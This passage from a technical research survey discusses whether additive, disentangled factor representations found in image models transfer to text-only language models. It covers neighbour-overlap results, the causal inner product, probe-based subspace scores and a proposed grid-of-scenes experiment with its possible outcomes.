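Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. For each one, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. Koepke and colleagues obtained an overlap of 13.5% on this set, but only 0.8% when they searched among 15 million images. Pairs of models for the same kind of data still overlapped by 35% to 62% in the larger searches. When there are few images, both models may match a car to any other car. When there are millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

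When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of images instead of the nearest ten, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but not fine structure. Their ImageNet results are less clear-cut. They compared how models rank the distances between all pairs of items, giving the language models detailed captions. Agreement between vision and language models was 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models, but 77% to 85% within single categories, where one would expect the fine differences to show. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text does not explain the whole gap.

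Neighbour tests do not directly measure separation. Two models could both store a car's pose and make in separate directions but have different nearest neighbours because one gives pose more weight. Two models could also have the same nearest neighbours because they mix the factors in the same way.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) provide stronger evidence for a shared structure by testing directions that change a model's output. For each word, they calculated which direction at a given layer most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then used some of the words to fit a single rotation that maps one model's directions to another's, and tested it on the rest.

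The rotation mapped the "dog"-to-"elephant" step from Llama-3.1-8B, which learned from text alone, into Qwen3-VL-2B, which also processes images. Adding the rotated step to the image vectors for a photograph of a dog changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer to "elephant". Rotations also worked in both directions between language models and image classifiers trained without text, though the classifiers had learned categories that people named. Between language models, a rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map.

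A rotation preserves the angles between factors' directions but not their alignment with the coordinates. Murphy and Brostow's result therefore makes it more plausible that findings about subspace separation carry over from images to text, but it does not support the same conclusion for axis-aligned separation. Their tests between text and images also used object categories, and Koepke and colleagues found the most stable agreement on this kind of coarse structure. The tests did not cover tense, negation or the roles of buyer and seller, which are often not visible in a photograph.

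## What a fair test of transfer would need

No published experiment appears to have measured the same factors in the same way in an image model and a text-only model. The closest comparison is between CLIP's image and text encoders, which learned together from pictures and captions. A fair test would keep the factors and measurements fixed and change only the input and the model. Researchers could run it with existing models, and recent work on text supplies most of the methods.

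### One grid in pictures and in words

A fair test needs factors that both a picture and a sentence can express. Four that would work are the kind of object, its colour, the number of objects and the place, each with five values.

| Factor | One of the five values | A phrase that implies it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | umbrella | what people open when it rains |
| Colour | red | the colour of a ripe tomato |
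| Number | two | one for each twin |
| Place | beach | in the sand beside the waves |

Every scene would have a value for all four factors, so no sentence would lack one, unlike the POS sentences that have no adverb. All the objects in a scene would have the same colour, so a model would not need to work out which colour belongs to which object. Every combination of values would occur equally often, so no factor would predict another, whereas a city's country predicts its language.

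For each combination, researchers would make 20 pictures with different viewpoints and lighting, and write 20 sentences. Half of the sentences would name the values, as in "Two red umbrellas stood on the beach." The other half would imply some of them: "Each of the twins had planted an umbrella, the colour of a ripe tomato, in the sand beside the waves."

The implied values address the objection that a caption already separates its factors into different words. For example, *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) reports that in embedding models from Google and Mistral, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" was almost as close to the vector for "red ball" as the vector for "red-colored ball" was. A model that merely averaged its word vectors would also show this additive structure.

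Implied values help only if the phrases that imply them vary. If "ripe tomato" were the only phrase implying red, "tomato" would just be another word for red. Each value therefore needs about ten phrases with no content words in common, five for training the probes and five for testing them. People should also check that readers can recover every value, which readers could not do for gender in dSentences.

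Varying the wording can cause a problem, because a language model's vectors also reflect the wording itself. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) gives the example of "boat", which is lowercase, starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". In Llama-2-7B, king − man + woman gave a vector close to "queen" in a smaller subspace that represents meaning.

Averaging over the 20 sentences removes much of this variation, but what remains would look like a departure from additivity. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, solve this by splitting the observations for each combination into two halves, estimating every part of the representation separately in each half, and taking the dot product of the two estimates. Squaring a single estimate gives a positive size even if the estimate is pure noise, but the dot product of two unrelated noise vectors is zero on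 average, so only differences that recur in both halves count.

### Seventeen vectors for 625 combinations

Four factors with five values each make 5⁴ = 625 combinations, so each model has 625 average vectors. Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, splits these vectors exactly into an overall mean, a part for each factor, and parts for interactions between factors. The R² measure adds up the single-factor parts. The interaction part for "red umbrella" is what red umbrellas have in common beyond the mean and the separate parts for red and umbrella.

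The five parts for colour add up to zero, so four of them determine the fifth. An additive model therefore has 1 + 4 × 4 = 17 free vectors. The last column shows how much of the variation each kind of part would account for, on average, if the 625 vectors were random.

| Kind of part | Calculation | Free vectors | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 1 | 1 | – |
| Single factors | 4 × 4 | 16 | 2.6% |
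| Pairs of factors | 6 × 4² | 96 | 15.4% |
| Three factors | 4 × 4³ | 256 | 41.0% |
| All four factors | 4⁴ | 256 | 41.0% |
| Total | | 625 | 100% |

Chance would thus give an R² of only 0.026 for additive factorization, compared with about 0.5 for the grid of nine combinations that Zhang and Marin-Llobet used for language and topic counts. The encoder's size would not force an additive result either. Its 768 coordinates have room for the 624 dimensions that 625 arbitrary points can span, whereas additive vectors need at most 16.

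If the vectors were perfectly additive, 17 well-chosen combinations would determine the other 608. Uselis and colleagues give the general formula, 1 + k(n − 1) for k factors with n values each. Real vectors are only partly additive, so a test should use more than 17. Uselis and colleagues trained their probes on 10% of combinations, which would be about 62 here.

A stricter test would hold out whole pairs. Researchers could remove five of the 25 pairings of object and colour, such as red umbrellas and blue kettles, choosing them so that each object and each colour appears in exactly one removed pairing. Each pairing occurs with 25 combinations of number and place, so this holds out 125 combinations and leaves 500 for training. Researchers would then fit the additive model and train the probes on the 500, and test whether the model predicts the vectors of the other 125 and whether the probes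 identify their factors. With random vectors, the R² on the held-out combinations would be slightly below zero. The same procedure works for all six pairs of factors.

Holding out a pairing such as "red umbrella" from a probe's training data tests whether the probe generalizes, not whether the pretrained model does, because the model's own training data almost certainly mentions red umbrellas. Testing the model's generalization requires training small image and text models from scratch without the held-out pairings. Researchers should use several random seeds, because in the image VAEs the seed often mattered more than the method.

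### Additive tests on text-only embeddings

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) have already tested additivity on text in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, using 2,458 sentences from dialogues with virtual assistants. Each sentence has labels for the kinds of information it mentions. For example, a request for an adventure film at a cinema in Newark has the labels "location", "theater name" and "genre". The dataset has 47 labels in 90 combinations.

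Guo and colleagues averaged the sentence vectors for each combination and left out one combination at a time. They fitted one vector per label to the other 89 averages, then predicted the missing average by adding the vectors for its labels. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with shuffled labels. The table shows how close the predictions were, and how often the correct combination was among the five nearest to the prediction.

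| Embedding model | Cosine, true labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Among nearest five, true labels | Among nearest five, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 4.7% |

The sums identified the right combination more than ten times as often as they did with shuffled labels, which is good evidence of additive structure. But the labels record only the kind of information, so "Newark" and "Boston" both count as "location". The test shows whether a vector encodes that a sentence names a place, but not whether it encodes which place. Sentences with the same label may also share words, such as "movie".

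Guo and colleagues applied the test to BERT at several stages of training. Before training, the cosine was 0.988 with both true and shuffled labels, and they conclude that additive structure emerges during training. Yet the untrained model placed the right combination among the nearest five 44% of the time, compared with 48% after two million training steps. They do not report the shuffled rate for BERT, but if it was about 4%, as in the other models, most of the trained model's success came from the words and the architecture.

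The choice of baseline also affects how SBERT's layers compare. The cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78 at the last layer, which Guo and colleagues interpret as a drop in compositionality. But the shuffled baseline falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the advantage over chance is largest at the last layer. Retrieval does fall slightly, from a peak of 66% to 59%.

Houghton and colleagues studied a different kind of grid, in which words such as "walk" occur in two grammatical classes, noun and verb. They split each vector into a part for the word, a part for the class and an interaction specific to that word in that class. Across six pretrained transformers and two linguistic categories, the interaction accounted for less than 1% of the variation at the input layer, rising to between 5% and 24% in later layers. With only two classes, the interaction would account for about 50% if the vectors were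 unrelated, so each vector is mostly the sum of its word and class parts.

Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial language in which the effects of word and class were purely additive. At the largest size, networks with a non-linear activation function (ReLU) still developed an interaction that typically accounted for about 0.6% of the variation. A slight departure from additivity can therefore come from the network rather than the language.

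Larger departures can be useful. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models prompts about an event "between January 13 and March 13" that lasts as long as one between May 13 and a date the model must supply. The model must work out the interval between January and March. In the analysis of variance, such a relation can appear only in the interaction of the two months, not in the separate part for either month.

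In Llama-3.1-8B, removing this interaction around layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy. From about layer 18, the model relied on the interaction of all three months instead, and replacing the vector with only the mean and this three-way interaction raised accuracy above the unmodified model's. An R² below 1 is therefore not always a fault, and the test should report every row of the table of parts, not only the additive share. Large interactions would be more surprising in the umbrella scenes, which do not require the model to compute any relation between factors.

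Results from one language model may also not hold for another. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the vectors of whole words with the sums of the vectors for their pieces, and the models fell into three distinct groups. In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the sums resembled the whole-word vectors very little, and only at the embedding layer, before the first transformer layer.

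### Models and baselines

| Model | Input | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | Pictures | Shows what a model learns from images without captions |
| BERT | Sentences | Shows what an encoder learns from text without images |
| Llama 3.1 | Sentences | Allows interventions on generated answers |
| CLIP image encoder | Pictures | Compared with DINO, suggests what captions add |
| CLIP text encoder | Sentences | Compared with BERT, suggests what images add |
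| Untrained copy of each | Same as the trained model | Shows what the input and architecture already provide |
| Word counts | Sentences | Shows what a probe can read from the words that occur |
| Average of fixed word vectors | Sentences | Shows what single-word associations provide |

The word-count baseline should identify values almost perfectly in sentences that name them, but fall to 20%, the rate for guessing among five values, when new phrases only imply them. The other bag-of-words baseline, an average of fixed word vectors, could still do better than guessing on implied values, because "tomato" occurs near "red" in ordinary text. A text encoder has to beat this average too to show that it combines words in context.

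The comparisons between CLIP and the other encoders are only suggestive, because the models also differ in size and training data. Comparing the MultiBERTs, versions of BERT trained from different random seeds, would show how much of any gap is due to chance. Researchers would also need at least one language model besides Llama.

### Which scores survive a change of coordinates

Two networks can compute the same function with different internal coordinates. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that a claim about representations is incomplete until researchers state which changes of coordinates should leave it true. The table applies this idea to the measures in the proposed test.

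| Measure | Unchanged by any rotation | Unchanged by any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information gap, DCI disentanglement | No | No |
| Angles between factor directions | Yes | No |
| R² without whitening | Yes | No |
| R² after whitening | Yes | Yes |
| Exact number of dimensions per factor | Yes | Yes |

Testing whether the β-VAE's success on dSprites carries over to language models requires axis-aligned scores, because that success was axis-aligned. But a low score may only mean that the factors are rotated relative to the axes. Subspace scores detect separation in any direction, but they cannot show that a model uses it.

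Interventions fill that gap by testing whether the model uses the structure. Arora and colleagues found that the interactions of the other two pairs of months were also strongly organised by the interval between the months, yet removing either interaction hardly changed the answers. But an intervention can fail if the model keeps a copy of the same information elsewhere, so a fair test should report all three kinds of measurement.

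The test should also read vectors from the residual stream, the main vector that each layer updates, rather than from attention queries or keys. Attention compares query vectors with key vectors by their dot products. In the basic transformer design, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose can change the angles between queries and between keys without changing the model's output. Yao and colleagues conclude that these angles are not properties of the model's function. This particular transformation does not affect the residual stream.

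### The causal inner product

The final layer of a language model has a similar freedom. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write λ for the model's vector for the text so far and γ(y) for its vector for a possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λᵀγ(y)). Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A, and every text vector by the inverse transpose of A, changes nothing:

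```
( A⁻ᵀ λ )ᵀ ( A γ )  =  λᵀ A⁻¹ A γ  =  λᵀ γ
```

Suppose a model represents "king" as the vector (0, 0), "queen" as (1, 0), the French "roi" as (0, 1) and "reine" as (1, 1). The step from male to female is (1, 0), at right angles to the step from English to French, (0, 1). Now let A turn every (x, y) into (x + y, y). The step from male to female is still (1, 0), but the step from English to French becomes (1, 1), at 45 degrees to it. The original and transformed models make identical predictions, so training alone cannot determine which angle is right.

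The angle between two vectors depends on the inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The ordinary, or Euclidean, rule multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. Park and colleagues look for a rule that reflects meaning instead. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed, like gender and language in the four words above. They call an inner product causal if it makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

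To find one, they assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated. For example, learning that a random word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The derivation has four steps:

1. Write the unknown inner product as uᵀMv. Take as many mutually separable concepts as the space has dimensions, scale their directions to length 1 under this product, and make them the columns of a matrix G. Since they are perpendicular, GᵀMG = I, the identity matrix. It follows that M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
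2. The columns of MG are the vectors that read each concept from a word. Since the readings are uncorrelated, GᵀM Cov(γ) MG is a diagonal matrix, D⁻¹. Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary.
3. Step 1 also gives MG = (Gᵀ)⁻¹. Substituting this into step 2 gives Cov(γ) = G D⁻¹ Gᵀ.
4. Nothing in the theory determines D. Park and colleagues choose D = I, so Cov(γ) = GGᵀ = M⁻¹.

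The result is

```
⟨u, v⟩  =  uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v
```

In the example, the original four word vectors have a variance of 0.25 in each coordinate and no covariance, so the inner product of the gender and language steps is 0. After the transformation, the inverse covariance matrix has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8), and the inner product of the steps (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 4 − 4 = 0. Gender and language are now perpendicular in both models.

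The same matrix gives a direction for interventions. According to the theory, adding a multiple of Cov(γ)⁻¹u to the text vector λ changes the concept with direction u without affecting separable concepts. When Park and colleagues did this in LLaMA-2-7B after the words "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word.

They tested 27 concepts in that model, such as verb tense, gender and translation between languages. All but one, the relation of a thing to its part, had a consistent direction. Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. The Euclidean product also worked fairly well in LLaMA-2 but failed in the newer Gemma-2B, where the causal product still worked. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* suggests that the Euclidean product sometimes works because gradient descent can favour solutions in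 which independent concepts are almost perpendicular in the ordinary sense, even though the training objective does not require it.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the theory to concepts with more than two values. The test needs this extension because colour and place each have five values. *When Language Representations Interact* applies the causal product to 28 pairs of languages in three multilingual models and finds the language concepts largely separable.

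These results need a stronger baseline. Dividing out the covariance is a form of whitening, which pushes word vectors apart regardless of their meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found that categories made of random words, such as "toaster" and "penguin", looked just as perpendicular. Joy and sadness, which ought to point in opposite directions, did too, as did concepts in a model with random word vectors.

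The causal product did not make everything perpendicular in LLaMA-2, since related concepts, such as different verb endings, had clearly non-zero products. But some of these concepts share words, which could produce non-zero products by itself. The steps from "accept" to "accepts" and from "accept" to "accepted" start from the same vector, so their cosine would be 0.5 even if the three words had perpendicular vectors of equal length.

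A fair test should therefore report angles under both inner products at the language model's final layer, and compare them with angles for shuffled factor labels and for an untrained model. The derivation does not cover middle layers, or encoders such as DINO that have no word vectors at their output. The whitened R² and the number of dimensions are safer than angles for comparing all the models.

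### Measuring encoders that do not generate text

RAVEL's Cause and Iso scores depend on a model's answers, which encoders such as DINO do not produce. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, published in May, use probes instead. They first estimate a subspace for a concept, such as colour. They then train probes on the part of each vector inside the subspace and on the part outside it, which gives four scores:

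- **Retention** is the accuracy of a probe for colour inside the colour subspace. High is good.
- **Leakage** is the accuracy of a probe for colour outside it. Low is good.
- **Purity** is the error rate of a probe for another concept, such as place, inside the colour subspace. High is good.
- **Interference** is the error rate of a probe for place outside the colour subspace. Low is good, because removing colour should not damage place.

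They used separate data to estimate the subspace, train the probes and test them. They compared five ways of estimating the subspace, including logistic regression (the usual method for probes) and LEACE (which erases a concept from a representation). They applied these to BERT, a masked language model (one that learns to fill in missing words), using biographies labelled for gender and 28 professions. They also tested HuBERT, a speech model, on speech sounds and speaker identity. The "best possible" rows give the theoretical limits, in per cent.

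| Subspace | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in BERT | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| | Best possible | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession in BERT | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| | Best possible | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |
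| Speech sound in HuBERT | LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| | Best possible | 87.8 | 7.8 | 97.3 | 20.1 |
| Speaker in HuBERT | LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| | Best possible | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 12.2 |

Logistic regression found a gender subspace in BERT's vectors from which a probe could predict gender almost perfectly. With that subspace removed, a new probe still predicted gender from the rest of the vector with 98.7% accuracy. BERT's vectors therefore encode gender in more than one subspace, which the first probe's accuracy alone would not have shown. A conclusion about the geometry of one gender subspace may not hold for another.

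How separate two factors appear can also depend on which one is removed. Removing gender hardly affected profession, but removing the LEACE profession subspace raised the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Naowarat and colleagues point out that a one-dimensional gender subspace is unlikely to overlap much with anything. In HuBERT, the speaker subspace did not work well for speakers absent from the data used to find it. A larger subspace estimated from 1,172 speakers contained more speaker information, but also more information about speech sounds.

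The grid of scenes would remove some of these difficulties. Each factor has five equally common values, so guessing gives 20% accuracy for every factor, and four dimensions are enough to hold each factor's average vectors. That makes scores easier to compare across factors, though Naowarat and colleagues warn that scores from different models are comparable only after allowing for how well a probe performs on each model's whole vector. Researchers should estimate the subspaces from some phrases and test them on others, because a colour subspace could fit particular phrases just as the speaker subspace fitted particular speakers.

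### Interventions on the same grid

In the generative model, researchers would follow a description with an unfinished sentence such as "The colour of the umbrellas is". They would then replace the colour part of the vector with the colour part of another description's vector and score Cause and Iso, as in RAVEL.

Each combination has 4⁴ = 256 others that differ from it in all four factors. Swapping only between such combinations ensures that the correct answer about the replaced factor changes, which doesn't happen for language when both cities are English-speaking. The results should list Iso for each of the 12 ordered pairs of factors, because an average can hide one badly mixed pair, as it did for latitude and longitude. Replacing random subspaces of the same size would show how much any change of that size disturbs the answers.

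In CLIP, the corresponding test is to replace the colour part of an image vector and check whether the result matches a caption with the new colour and the old object, number and place. In DINO and BERT, researchers could change a factor at a middle layer, run the remaining layers and apply fixed probes to the final vector. This would show whether later layers preserve the change, but not whether the model uses the factor for a task.

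### Possible outcomes

| Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|
| DINO, BERT and Llama all beat their baselines on R² and held-out pairings, including with implied values, and interventions work in Llama | Subspace separation carries over from images to text for visible factors |
| The text models beat their baselines only when sentences name the values | The separation comes mostly from the words in the input |
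| CLIP's text encoder separates the factors, but BERT and Llama do not | Text alone may not be enough; images or CLIP's training objective probably help |
| DINO separates the factors, but no text model does | The image finding does not carry over, even for factors that both kinds of input can express |
| Subspace scores are high but axis-aligned scores are low in every model | The factors have separate directions, but the β-VAE's one-coordinate-per-factor result does not extend to these models |
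| R² and retention are high, but interventions in Llama fail | If leakage is high, the model may be using another copy; if it is low, the model may not use the factor in this form |
| Interactions are large, but probes still read the held-out pairings | The model represents particular combinations without losing the general factors |
| Probes succeed on held-out pairings, but small models trained without those pairings fail to describe or draw them | Separation helps with reading factors but is not enough for generating new combinations |
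| An untrained copy scores as high as the trained model | The input or architecture explains the result, not learning |
| Every model fails, including DINO | The grid or the measurements are probably at fault, and the test says nothing about transfer |
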